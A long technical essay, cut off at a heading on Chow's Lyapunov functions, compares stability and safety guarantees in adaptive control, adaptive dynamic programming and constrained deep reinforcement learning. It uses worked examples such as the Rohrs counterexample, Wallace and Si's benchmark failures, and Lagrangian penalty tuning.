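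When tracking and learning conflict, adaptive control puts good tracking first and treats learning as a bonus that comes when the signals happen to be rich enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov think this order is essential for real-time decisions, since a controller has to behave well before it has finished learning. Adaptive dynamic programming can't do without rich signals as easily, because it has to learn the optimal cost-to-go.

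### The proofs of 1980 and the Rohrs counterexample

The derivation above assumes that the controller can measure the whole state. Usually it can measure only some outputs, which makes the proof much harder because the controller has to estimate the hidden states with a model whose parameters are unknown. Between 1978 and 1980 several groups, including Narendra and Valavani, Feuer and Morse, and Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines, proved stability for linear plants whose state is only partly measured.

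Adaptive control's theorems assume the designer knows in advance an upper limit on the plant's number of states, which way its output moves when the input increases, and its *relative degree*, which is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears. They also assume the plant has no hidden internal motion that grows while the output stands still. Knowing the relative degree amounts to knowing how the plant behaves at very high frequencies. Engineers seldom know that, because every real plant has some fast vibration, sensor delay or actuator lag that the model omits.

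Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, challenged these proofs in his thesis and concluded that none of the algorithms he had studied could be used with confidence in a practical design (Rohrs, 1982). Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) presented the argument to other control engineers in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Lena Valavani had helped produce one of the proofs they challenged.

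*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), the full published version, presents the simulations. The controller has two adjustable settings and is designed for a plant with one state. The simulated plant also contains a fast, well-damped component that the designer is assumed to have ignored.

| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
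|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, then instability |
| 0 | 3 | output settles for a long time, then instability |

At the frequency 16.1, the plant's response lags half a cycle behind its input, so each correction reinforces the error. A designer could avoid this by keeping such frequencies out of the commands, but the last two runs are harder to guard against because no designer can choose the disturbances. In those runs, an operator watching the output would have seen a small, steady error and no cause for alarm while one of the controller's settings slowly drifted towards a value at which the loop fails.

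The one-state plant shows why the setting creeps. With the command at zero and a constant disturbance d, the plant becomes x' = (1 − k)x + d. The proof now gives V' = −2e² + ed, so V rises whenever e lies between zero and d/2. The controller holds the state near d/(k − 1), which is small but never zero. Since k' = Γx², the setting keeps growing without limit, roughly as the cube root of time. The idealised plant stays stable, and the error even shrinks. But if the control acts through the same fast component that Rohrs and colleagues used, the loop becomes unstable once k passes about 26, which takes around 5,300 units of time with Γ = 1 and d = 1. Halving the disturbance quadruples that time. Rohrs and colleagues report the same inverse-square pattern and warn that a smaller disturbance only postpones the failure.

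Rohrs and colleagues advised engineers to use the existing algorithms only where they could fall back on a known stable controller or some other "safety net". Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, replied in a commentary printed with their paper. He accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant command carries only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift along a curve of values that fit equally well until they reached a bad one. He proposed supplying a strong enough low-frequency signal, or stopping adaptation when the signal is poor, following the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues had already answered the first suggestion, arguing that excitation would not solve every problem because even with it the controller may tolerate only extremely small modelling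 errors.

Åström also thanked Rohrs for "challenging 'the adaptive establishment'" and said that the dispute had inspired a lot of work on robustness. Rohrs had shown that the assumptions of the 1980 theorems failed on every physical plant, although nobody had found a mistake in the theorems themselves. Researchers took this as a reason to prove better theorems.

### Robust adaptive control

Most of the repairs change the learning rule so that settings cannot drift. The simplest adds a leak, the term that machine-learning researchers would recognise as regularisation:

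k' = Γex − σk

With Γ = 1, σ = 0.01 and the same disturbance of 1, k now stops at about 5.3, well below 26. But the leak also operates without a disturbance. In that case, the state dies away as before, and then k slowly leaks below 1, where the plant is unstable again. The state climbs back to about 0.7 before the controller brings it down. Smaller rises follow, and the state finally settles at 0.1 instead of zero. The engineer has given up perfect tracking for *uniform ultimate boundedness*, a guarantee that errors enter some bound and stay there.

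Engineers call sudden episodes of large error like these *bursting*. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe another form, in which disturbances push poorly determined settings to values that make the loop unstable. The plant then oscillates violently, and the oscillation provides the missing information. The settings recover, and the drift begins again. They regard bursting as a risk for any system that identifies and controls a plant at the same time without persistent excitation.

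Another repair, *projection*, confines the settings to a range that the designer knows to contain the right value. If the designer in the example knows that a is no more than 5, then k never needs to exceed 7, and capping it there prevents the drift to 26. Projection is only as reliable as this prior knowledge. For a long time, proofs that projection works despite neglected dynamics also held only for limited initial conditions. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, removed that restriction for linear plants whose states the controller can measure, but still described the general question as a long-standing problem.

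Another approach keeps the learning rule unchanged and requires enough excitation. Narendra and Annaswamy proved in 1986 that everything stays bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. For the plant in the example, that multiple is one half. With a constant command of 1, a disturbance of −1 only moves the final k from 3 to 2, but with a disturbance of −3, k grows without bound.

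### How far the guarantees reach

Adaptive control's best argument is that some controllers have to work from the first minute of operation. When an aircraft loses part of a control surface, for example, the controller has to cope at once with a change that nobody has rehearsed. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that most adaptive controllers work from any starting condition and need no training, exploration or simulation beforehand. Q-learning, which has to keep trying every action, has no such guarantee.

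This argument has some support in practice. Annaswamy and Fradkov list uses of adaptive control in guided munitions, experimental aircraft, ship autopilots, paper machines and cement mills, but admit that industry has adopted it more slowly than model predictive control. Half a century after the accident, NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reported that an adaptive controller planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrowed ideas from the X-15.

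One objection is that the guarantees cover only plants whose equations the designer already knows, apart from a few numbers. Adaptive control theorists reply that the requirements on the known part can be quite loose. In the 1990s, *backstepping* removed the matching condition for a large class of nonlinear plants by building the Lyapunov function one equation at a time. In the two-state plant above, the designer first treats x₂ as the control for x₁, works out what value x₂ should take, and then uses u to drive x₂ to that value.

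Neural networks loosen the requirement further by letting the designer control a plant x' = f(x) + u without knowing the function f at all. A network can approximate f as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, f(x) ≈ w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …, so the unknown numbers are now the weights. The controller subtracts its current estimate of f and adds −2x + 2r. The earlier proof then applies almost unchanged, with each estimated weight changing at the rate Γeφᵢ(x). Any part of f the network cannot represent acts like the disturbance d, so the robust modifications are necessary here too, and the guarantee is usually a bound on the error.

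This works because the weights enter the sum linearly, which lets the awkward terms cancel. The weights in a deep network's inner layers do not enter linearly. Many designers therefore trained a multilayer network in advance, froze the inner layers and adapted only the last one. In 2021 Annaswamy and Fradkov could cite very few methods that also adjusted the inner layers. They described an open problem in which the controller is a trained deep network and the plant then changes without warning. They expected such a system to be highly prone to bursting as its weights drifted.

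In 2022 Omkar Patil, Warren Dixon and colleagues published learning rules for every layer of a deep network, with a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error goes to zero. The method replaces the exact cancellation with a linear approximation to the effect of the inner weights, and a switching term in the control overcomes the approximation error. The proof is a counterexample to the claim that stability proofs cannot extend to deep networks, but it does not show that the weights converge to the right values. The abrupt switching also requires the actuators to respond quickly, and Rohrs had found the earlier theorems weak on this point.

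Vernade and colleagues avoid the difficulty by dividing the work. Their test case is the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers often use to compare reinforcement learning algorithms. A deep reinforcement learning program sets target movements for the six joints, and MRAC keeps each joint on target when the mechanics change. For MRAC, they approximate each joint as a separate linear system with two states and treat all the nonlinear effects as a disturbance. The model is crude, and they say it is useful only if the disturbance is small. Any stability proof for this arrangement covers how well the joints follow their targets, but not whether the target movements are safe.

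## Adaptive dynamic programming's case: learn the optimal controller and prove it stable

Model-reference adaptive control cannot improve on the behaviour the designer chose in advance. Researchers in adaptive dynamic programming (ADP) want the controller to discover the best behaviour from experience. This problem is harder than adaptive control's, but the standard of proof is the same, and ADP researchers have proved many theorems that meet it. But when two ADP researchers tested four of the field's main algorithms on a simulated pole on a cart, all four failed.

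### From adaptive critics to stability proofs

The basic design came from Paul Werbos and is known as the *adaptive critic*. Its two parts learn together: the *critic* estimates the cost-to-go, and the *actor*, which is the controller, adjusts its actions to lower that estimate. In the simplest version, the critic learns the cost-to-go itself. In another, it learns the slope, meaning how the cost-to-go changes with each state variable. The actor mainly needs the slope, because it gives the direction in which the cost-to-go falls.

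In the 2000s, control engineers began adding proofs. Many of them worked with Frank Lewis at the University of Texas at Arlington. In 2008, Lewis, Asma Al-Tamimi and Murad Abu-Khalaf published a convergence proof for nonlinear plants that change in discrete time steps. Derong Liu and Qinglai Wei later extended such proofs to critics that have a small error at every step. The engineers borrowed their main technique from adaptive control, treating the weights of the critic and actor networks as the adjustable parameters in a Lyapunov proof.

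Most physical plants change continuously over time. In *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control*, Wallace and Si found that most later work on such plants builds on four algorithms: integral reinforcement learning (Draguna Vrabie and Lewis, 2009), synchronous policy iteration (Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Lewis, 2010), robust ADP (Yu Jiang and Zhong-Ping Jiang, 2014), and continuous-time value iteration (Tao Bian and Zhong-Ping Jiang, 2022). All four approximately solve the same equation.

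### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

This equation is the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation. At any state, the best action minimizes the sum of the rate at which the plant incurs cost and the rate at which the cost-to-go changes. This minimum is zero, so under the best policy the cost-to-go falls exactly as fast as cost accumulates.

ADP theorems usually concern *control-affine* plants, in which the action enters only through multiplication by some function of the state:

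x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f and g can be nonlinear, and the equations of many robots and aircraft have this form. If the cost accumulates at the rate Q(x) + Ru² and J is the optimal cost-to-go, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation for one state variable is

0 = minimum over u of [ Q(x) + Ru² + (dJ/dx)(f(x) + g(x)u) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best action, u = −(g/2R) × dJ/dx. Substituting it back leaves an equation for J alone:

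Q + f × dJ/dx − (g²/4R) × (dJ/dx)² = 0

For the plant x' = x + u from the adaptive control example, with a cost rate of x² + u², we can try J = px². The equation reduces to 1 + 2p − p² = 0, so p = 1 + √2, or about 2.414, and the best controller is u = −2.414x.

The equation is rarely this easy to solve. With several state variables, J has a slope in each direction, and the equation contains products of those slopes. This makes it a nonlinear partial differential equation, which has no general formula for its solution. Solving it on a grid with 100 values per variable takes 10,000 points for two variables and 10 billion for five. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. The equation also contains f and g, which may not be available to a learning controller.

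### Policy iteration

The squared slope comes from the minimisation over u. For a fixed policy there is nothing to minimise, and the equation for that policy's cost-to-go is linear. *Policy iteration* takes advantage of this by alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it. David Kleinman worked out the method for linear plants with quadratic costs in 1968. In the example it runs as follows:

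1. Choose a gain k for which u = −kx stabilises the plant.
2. Find the cost-to-go px² of that controller by solving 2(1 − k)p + 1 + k² = 0.
3. Replace k with p, the gain that the formula for the best action gives, and return to step 2.

The equation in step 2 is a Lyapunov equation. Its solution is the controller's cost-to-go and therefore a Lyapunov function, so every evaluation produces a stability certificate.

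Starting from k = 3, the next three gains are 2.5, 2.4167 and 2.41422, approaching the optimum of 2.41421. Kleinman proved that every gain in such a sequence stabilises the plant, that the cost never rises from one gain to the next, and that the gains converge to the optimum.

The proof requires the first gain to stabilize the system. If the designer starts from k = 0.5, which is too weak to stop the state growing, step 2 gives p = −1.25, a negative total even though every cost is positive. Further rounds converge to k = −0.414, the other root of the quadratic, and with this gain the state grows faster than with no control.

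Randal Beard extended the result to nonlinear plants in the 1990s. If the first policy stabilises the plant throughout some region, so do all the later ones, and the set of starting states from which the policy succeeds never shrinks. This is attractive for a learning system because every intermediate policy is usable. But the guarantee requires solving the evaluation step exactly every time, which is rarely possible for a nonlinear plant, even with a perfect model.

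### Replacing the model with measurements

Vrabie and Lewis's integral reinforcement learning obtains the same evaluation from data. The cost-to-go at the start of an interval, minus the cost-to-go at the end, must equal the cost incurred in between:

J(x at start) − J(x at end) = total cost over the interval

Suppose the controller u = −3x runs for half a second from x = 1. The state falls to 0.368, and the accumulated cost is 2.162. Then p × (1² − 0.368²) = 2.162, so p = 2.5, which matches Kleinman's first result. The calculation used only the measured states and the cost, not the coefficient of x in the plant's equation. The improvement step still needs g, the effect of the action.

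With more state variables, the critic is a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state, called a *basis*. Each interval gives one equation in the unknown weights, and the algorithm fits the weights to all the equations by least squares.

A digital controller has to estimate the accumulated cost from samples. Cao and Pan (2024) showed in *Impact of Computation in Integral Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Control* that the estimation rule can significantly affect the resulting controller. In the example, averaging the cost rates at the two ends of the interval gives p = 3.28 instead of 2.5. Adding a midpoint sample and using Simpson's rule gives 2.51.

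Reinforcement learning researchers worked on this problem too. Sutton and Jaeyoung Lee developed differential and integral forms of policy iteration, which they present as reinforcement learning in *Policy Iterations for Reinforcement Learning Problems in Continuous Time and Space* (2017). Wallace and Si consider the methods' assumptions quite stringent.

Vamvoudakis and Lewis's method no longer takes turns. The critic and actor both change continuously while the plant runs. Suppose the critic estimates the cost-to-go as cx² and the actor applies u = −wx. If the critic were right, the cost rate plus the predicted change in cost-to-go would be zero. The actual sum is the *Bellman error*:

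δ = (1 + w²)x² + 2c(1 − w)x²

The critic moves c in the direction that reduces δ², and the actor moves w towards c, with extra terms that the stability proof needs. Both c and w settle at 2.414. This method learns continuously, but the designer must know f as well as g, because the critic has to predict how the state will move.

### What the theorems assume and conclude

In Wallace and Si's account, all four theorems apply to control-affine plants in a bounded region, with f and g continuous. All four also require a basis that can closely approximate the optimal cost-to-go, but their other conditions differ.

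| Method | Model needed | Starting controller | Condition on the data | Conclusion about stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral reinforcement learning | g | stabilising | enough independent equations | every new controller is stabilising |
| Synchronous policy iteration | f and g | stabilising, and of a form the actor can represent | persistent excitation | state and weight errors are uniformly ultimately bounded |
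| Robust ADP | neither | stabilising, and able to keep the state in a known region during probing | similar to persistent excitation | every new controller is stabilising |
| Continuous-time value iteration | neither | none in theory, a stabilising one in practice | similar to persistent excitation | the final controller drives the state close to the target |

Value iteration can start without a stabilising controller only if someone resets the plant whenever it leaves the region, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a real plant in operation.

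Under all four theorems, the learned controller also comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes, given enough basis functions, but none of the theorems gives the number needed.

The theorem for synchronous policy iteration guarantees *uniform ultimate boundedness*, the same kind of guarantee that adaptive control gives with a leak. "Uniform" means that the time the errors take to enter the bound does not depend on the starting time. The theorem allows the bound to be large. It cannot be zero because the basis cannot represent the cost-to-go perfectly and because the designer adds a probing signal to the action to keep the data informative. With a probe of 5 cos t, the state of the example plant swings between about −2.9 and 2.9 for as long as the probe lasts, even under the optimal controller. These errors are uniformly ultimately bounded, but the guarantee is of little use if states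 above 2 are dangerous.

### Wallace and Si's tests

Brent Wallace and Jennie Si of Arizona State University are ADP researchers, and Si co-edited the field's 2004 handbook. They noticed that the four algorithms' inventors had mostly tested them on small examples with known answers, so Wallace and Si ran all four on the same problems.

Their first plant has two state variables and a known optimal cost-to-go, ½x₁² + x₂² + x₂⁴. They tried 80 starting states with three choices of basis. The first basis contained exactly the three terms of that function, and the second added one unnecessary term. The third, which resembled what a designer who did not know the function might pick, had seven terms but lacked x₂⁴. A direct fit showed that these seven terms could still approximate the function well. The final test was the pole on a cart.

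| Test | Integral reinforcement learning | Synchronous policy iteration | Robust ADP | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact basis | converges | converges | converges unless probing is strong | mostly converges, once strong probing has an added slow component |
| One extra term | converges | converges | converges unless probing is strong | fails under strong probing |
| Realistic basis | weights diverge | state diverges after about 35 seconds | answer depends on the starting state | weights diverge |
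| Pole on a cart | state diverges after two updates | learning stops | final controller does not stabilise | weights diverge |

For the cart, Wallace and Si started from a standard linear quadratic design that already balanced the pole. None of the four algorithms converged to a better controller, and the new controllers from integral reinforcement learning and robust ADP let the pole fall.

Wallace and Si mainly blame poor *conditioning*. The condition number of a set of equations is the largest factor by which a small relative error in the data can grow in the solution. For integral reinforcement learning, this number averaged about 100,000 with the exact basis, 560,000 with one extra term and 580 billion with the realistic basis.

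In the one-state example, if a sensor misreads the state at the start of the interval by 0.001 and everything else is exact, the estimate of p is 2.494 instead of 2.5 when the interval starts at x = 1, but 2.01 when it starts at x = 0.01. As the controller brings the state to its target, the differences that the algorithm learns from shrink until errors outweigh them. Vrabie and Lewis had avoided this by collecting data from many random starting states. Wallace and Si accept that procedure as legitimate but say that a controller learning in operation cannot use it.

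Synchronous policy iteration failed for a related reason, although it does not solve such equations. In the one-state plant with c = w = 3, its published rule changes c at a rate proportional to x⁴/(16x⁴ + 1)². Learning is about 35 times slower at x = 0.1 than at x = 1, and nearly 9,000 times slower at x = 10. On the cart, learning nearly stopped, and raising the learning rate a hundredfold did not help. With the realistic basis on the two-state plant, a probe with an amplitude above about 3.5 eventually destabilised the plant, and a weaker one left the weights frozen. Wallace and Si found no setting in between that worked.

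Wallace and Si could not find settings that made Vamvoudakis and Lewis's published actor rule work, so they used a modified rule from the inventors' own code, which the stability theorem does not cover. That failure is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, although it suggests that the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Conditioning also does not fully explain the results, because robust ADP had a condition number of only 155 with the realistic basis and still produced inconsistent answers. A likely reason is that the basis lacked the x₂⁴ term. When a basis cannot represent the answer, the best fit depends on where the data came from.

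The results also don't apply to all of ADP. Wallace and Si consider the discrete-time branch much more successful, and cite work on power systems, powered prosthetic legs and the control of an Apache helicopter. They suggest that the complexity needed to prove the continuous-time theorems contributes to the continuous-time methods' difficulties. The theorems may all be correct, but on the problems tested, the numerical calculations failed before there were enough basis functions for the theorems to apply.

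### Good controllers suppress the probing signal

Wallace and Si (2023), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, traced the shortage of useful data to the standard way of probing. Designers add the probing signal to the controller's output, so it enters the plant at the same point as many real disturbances, such as a gust that acts like an unwanted movement of a control surface. Feedback is meant partly to cancel such disturbances, so it counteracts the probing signal too.

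If the example plant is controlled by u = −kx + d, where d is a constant probe, the state settles at d/(k − 1). With k = 2 the state moves by the full amount of the probe, but with k = 21 it moves by only a twentieth of that. The second controller holds the plant much steadier, and for the same reason its data contain much less information.

Feldbaum's dual control had already described a tension between steady operation and learning. Wallace and Si measured how severe it can be in a realistic model of a hypersonic aircraft. The controller for the angle of climb weakens a probing signal by a factor of about 20 at the most favourable frequency, and by more than 100 for slow or fast signals. This is good for control, but it leaves a learning algorithm with almost no signal to learn from.

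Wallace and Si solve this by varying the command instead. A good controller suppresses disturbances but follows commands, so a designer can move the aircraft by changing the command. In the example, the controller becomes u = −k(x − r), where r is the command, and the state settles at kr/(k − 1), which is 1.05r when k = 21.

The command still acts through the feedback. Since −k(x − r) is the same as −kx + kr, commanding r = 1 is equivalent to adding a probe of 21, and Wallace and Si use this equivalence to show that the method fits into existing algorithms. The actuator must still supply the effort the movement requires, but the designer can choose directly how far the plant should move instead of guessing how large a probe is needed to overcome the feedback. Learning still requires the plant to leave its target, which matters if the surrounding states are dangerous.

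### The redesigned algorithms

Wallace and Si rebuilt integral reinforcement learning around this idea. Their version also collects all its data under one stabilising controller and reuses them at every iteration, so it never has to run an untested controller to learn. Its basis contains only squares and products of the state variables. It can also divide a plant into loosely connected parts and learn a controller for each. The hypersonic controller uses six variables, so its quadratic cost-to-go has 21 unknown coefficients. Splitting the problem into speed and angle of climb leaves two parts with 3 and 10 coefficients.

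They tested it on a simulated aircraft flying at fifteen times the speed of sound at 110,000 feet. The aircraft is unstable, and when the elevator moves to raise the nose, it first pushes the aircraft slightly downwards. The adaptive control theorems of 1980 exclude plants with this kind of reversed response.

| Version | Worst condition number |
|---|---|
| Original integral reinforcement learning | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
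| Redesigned, probe added to the action | 7.5 million |
| Redesigned, with varied commands | 880,000 |
| Varied commands, split in two | 123 for speed, 4,800 for angle of climb |

The original algorithm made the aircraft unstable at its first update, so Wallace and Si measured its condition number with the updates switched off. All the redesigned versions converged to the optimal controller. Even the one with a condition number of 7.5 million came within 0.005 of it, which suggests that poor conditioning does limited harm when the simulated measurements are nearly exact. Poor conditioning would probably matter more with real sensors.

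They then reduced the aircraft's lift by 25 per cent without telling the algorithm. After a command to change the angle of climb by one degree, the initial controller took 16.8 seconds to settle and overshot by 12.4 per cent. The learned controller took 10.3 seconds and overshot by 8.0 per cent. A controller designed with knowledge of the true lift would have taken 10.0 seconds and overshot by 7.6 per cent.

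Wallace and Si achieved this improvement by attempting less than the four earlier algorithms, which were meant to find the best nonlinear controller over a whole region. Their algorithm needs a stabilising controller and an approximate model to start. It learns the linear quadratic controller for small movements around steady flight, which Kleinman's method would find directly from an accurate model. The algorithm's stability guarantee comes from Kleinman's theorem and holds near the operating point.

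Even with good probing, the equations can be poorly conditioned. Wallace and Si (2023), in *Modulation-Enhanced Excitation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Symmetric Kronecker Products*, give an example in which actuator limits allow one state to vary only a tenth as much as another. Because the cost-to-go depends on squares, the tenfold difference becomes hundredfold in the equations, and the condition number reaches 138. Wallace and Si propose rescaling the variables before solving. The hypersonic aircraft has the same problem, since its speed can safely vary by 100 feet per second but its angle of climb cannot vary by 100 degrees.

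### Comparison with deep reinforcement learning

*A New, Physics-Informed Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Performance Guarantees* (Wallace and Si, 2024) compares its approach with fitted value iteration, a deep reinforcement learning method that learns to satisfy the HJB equation from simulated data but has no stability proof.

On a pendulum, the adaptive dynamic programming algorithm trained in a fifth of a second on 15 samples from a single run, while the standard deep reinforcement learning method took nearly two hours and more than 10 million runs. The deep method found the better controller when the model was accurate, but its advantage disappeared when the model was wrong by 25 per cent.

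The ADP algorithm settled a jet aircraft in 7.2 seconds after a change in the angle of climb, while the deep method took 14.4. But the jet's equations are linear, so a textbook linear quadratic controller is already optimal, and it also took 7.2 seconds. A test with a 25 per cent modelling error is a fairer measure of what the algorithm learned. In that test, the ADP algorithm took 6.4 seconds, the textbook controller 8.8 and the deep method 15.2.

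The strongest argument for ADP is that it needs less data than deep reinforcement learning. Wallace and Si (2025), in *Integral Performance Approximation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control*, point out that a hypersonic vehicle typically gets only a few test flights, so a method that needs millions of runs must learn in a simulator and inherits its errors. They prove that every policy their latest algorithm produces stabilises the plant, but this guarantee is also local.

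### Safe ADP

None of these theorems keeps the state out of a forbidden region that the designer has specified. A smaller group of researchers has tried to add this property. In 2019 Yongliang Yang, Vamvoudakis and colleagues proposed stretching the state's coordinates so that the boundary lies infinitely far away. If x must stay between −5 and 5, the algorithm works with

s = ln((5 + x)/(5 − x))

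When x is 4, s is 2.2. When x is 4.99, s is 6.9, and s grows without limit as x approaches 5. If the designer can prove that s always stays below some finite number, x never reaches the boundary. Even a loose bound on s is therefore enough to prove safety, while a loose bound on x may not be.

The method suits simple limits on individual variables. For more complicated regions, Max Cohen and Calin Belta (2023) supplement the learned policy with a separate barrier-function term that pushes the state back as it nears the boundary. The critic can then be badly wrong early in learning without making the system unsafe.

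In both approaches, the proof assumes that the actuator can deliver any input the formula produces. Suppose that u in the plant x' = x + u cannot exceed 4 in either direction. At x = 4.5, the state then rises at a rate of at least 0.5 whatever the controller does, and it will cross the boundary at 5. A probe or command that takes the state past 4 makes this crossing unavoidable, even though the state is still inside the permitted region.

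## Deep RL safety's case: constrain, test and scale what already works

By 2016, deep reinforcement learning programs had learned Atari games from the screen image and reached grandmaster level at Go. The stability theorems of adaptive control and adaptive dynamic programming did not cover such programs. Machine-learning researchers who worried about safety still started from these programs, because the programs solved problems that no method with a proof could handle. The researchers planned to give a program explicit limits, measure how often it broke them, and improve the method on harder tasks.

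### Hard-coded safeguards and formal proofs

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues note that a learning agent must sometimes take actions whose consequences it does not understand. Such an action may lose some points in a video game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. The usual exploration strategies pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, without accounting for danger. Following an unfamiliar plan for many steps could do even more harm than acting at random. But a little prior knowledge often helps a great deal. For example, someone who knows even a little about tigers can tell that reading a book about them is safer than buying one.

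Amodei and colleagues accept that a hard-coded safeguard is often enough in practice. A helicopter's designers can program it to override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For a program that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue mission, Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every failure in advance, so they want a more general method.

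That is a good argument against safeguards that each detect one kind of failure, but some safeguards do not need a list of failures. A barrier function needs a description of the forbidden region, and it then covers every route into it, including those the designer never imagined. Some of the agenda's own proposals work in a similar way, such as letting the agent explore freely wherever even its worst action is recoverable. The designer still has to know where the dangerous region is, and in a power grid that may be as hard as listing the failures.

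They set formal verification aside in half a sentence, saying without a citation that it is "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. This is plausible for large networks. To prove that a network never chooses a dangerous action, someone would have to define, in terms of pixels, which camera images show danger, and then cover every possible image in the proof.

But researchers can prove properties of the whole system without examining the network in this way, as Patil, Dixon and colleagues' later tracking proof shows. Another option is a *safety filter*, a separate component that replaces dangerous actions before they reach the plant. The designer can verify the filter without verifying the network. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent learning behind a sufficiently permissive filter eventually performs as well as one trained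 directly under the same hard constraints.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) write in *SB-TRPO* that such methods typically need an accurate model of the system they control and can require a lot of computation. Deep reinforcement learning researchers often have no such model outside a simulator. The 2016 objection to proofs is therefore much stronger for a robot in an unfamiliar building than for an aircraft whose equations engineers already know.

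### Constrained Markov decision processes

The simplest way to discourage dangerous behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is unsatisfactory because the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. The designer cannot calculate in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Ray and colleagues proposed that the field instead state safety requirements as limits, as engineers do in other safety-critical work.

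The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds two things to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem: a cost c(s, a), which is zero or positive and measures harm, and a limit d. (The engineers' cost, by contrast, measures how badly the controller is doing its task.) The agent must solve

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total of c(s, a) ≤ d

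With a known model and a finite number of states, linear programming solves this exactly. A deep reinforcement learning program usually has neither.

The word "expected" makes this requirement much weaker than the control theorists' definition of safety. Suppose that an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step costs 1 and the limit is 25, as in Ray and colleagues' experiments. Three imaginary robots all meet the limit:

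| Robot | Behaviour | Expected cost | Average cost in the worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 unsafe steps in every episode | 20 | 20 |
| B | no unsafe steps in 98% of episodes, 1,000 in the other 2% | 20 | 400 |
| C | no unsafe steps in 99% of episodes; in the other 1%, one step in which it hits a person at full speed | 0.01 | 0.2 |

An expected-cost limit of d guarantees only that the chance of an episode costing k or more is at most d/k. Here the chance of 1,000 unsafe steps can be as high as 2.5 per cent, so Robot B is acceptable. Ray and colleagues describe stricter alternatives, including a limit on the average cost of the worst episodes, which could rule out B. That limit would not rule out C, because the cost measures the number of unsafe steps, not their severity. Setting the cost of a collision at 10,000 would rule out C, but a robot that hit someone once in every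 400 episodes would still meet the expected-cost limit.

Wagner and colleagues think positive limits suit harms such as wear or battery use, where a little is tolerable, but they set the limit to zero for collisions. Since costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means the probability of any violation is zero. This is nearly the control theorists' definition, in which the state never enters the forbidden region. Most researchers have not taken this step. A limit on expected cost is still the most widely adopted formulation, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026).

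### Lagrangian penalties

The *Lagrangian method* keeps the penalty but adjusts its size automatically. The program maximises reward minus λ times cost. It raises λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the cost is below it.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses only its speed v, with an expected reward of 20v − v², an expected cost of 5v and a limit of 25. Without a penalty, the best speed is 10, which costs 50. With the penalty, the best speed is 10 − 2.5λ, so the right value of λ is 2, which gives a speed of 5. The program has to find that value by trial, starting from zero:

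| Change in λ per unit of excess cost | Cost in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 28.1 |
| 0.12 | 50 | 12.5 | 31.3 | 21.9 |

Both versions converge to 25. The slower one breaks the limit in every round on the way, and the faster one swings above and below it. This is the main objection to the method in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018). The final policy may be safe, but the method guarantees little about the policies the agent uses while learning.

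In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced the swings by changing how λ is updated. The usual rule accumulates past errors, which engineers call integral control. They added terms for the current error and its rate of change, making a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a type used throughout industry. The controller acts on the training process, and the robot's own behaviour still has no stability proof.

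### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to satisfy the limit, or nearly so. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate from these records how a small change in the policy would affect both totals.
3. Choose the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within d and the average change in the action probabilities within a bound δ.

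If no change within the bound would meet the limit, the method ignores reward and only reduces cost. The bound δ defines a *trust region*, within which the predictions should be reasonably accurate. Achiam and colleagues proved how wrong they can be:

expected cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest.

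This theorem, unlike most in adaptive dynamic programming, applies to neural networks of any design, but its bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the extra term is 140. If an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted cost of the worst possible policy is only 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that would satisfy the limit exactly, but expected its steps to be too small to be practical.

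### Chow's Lyapunov functions

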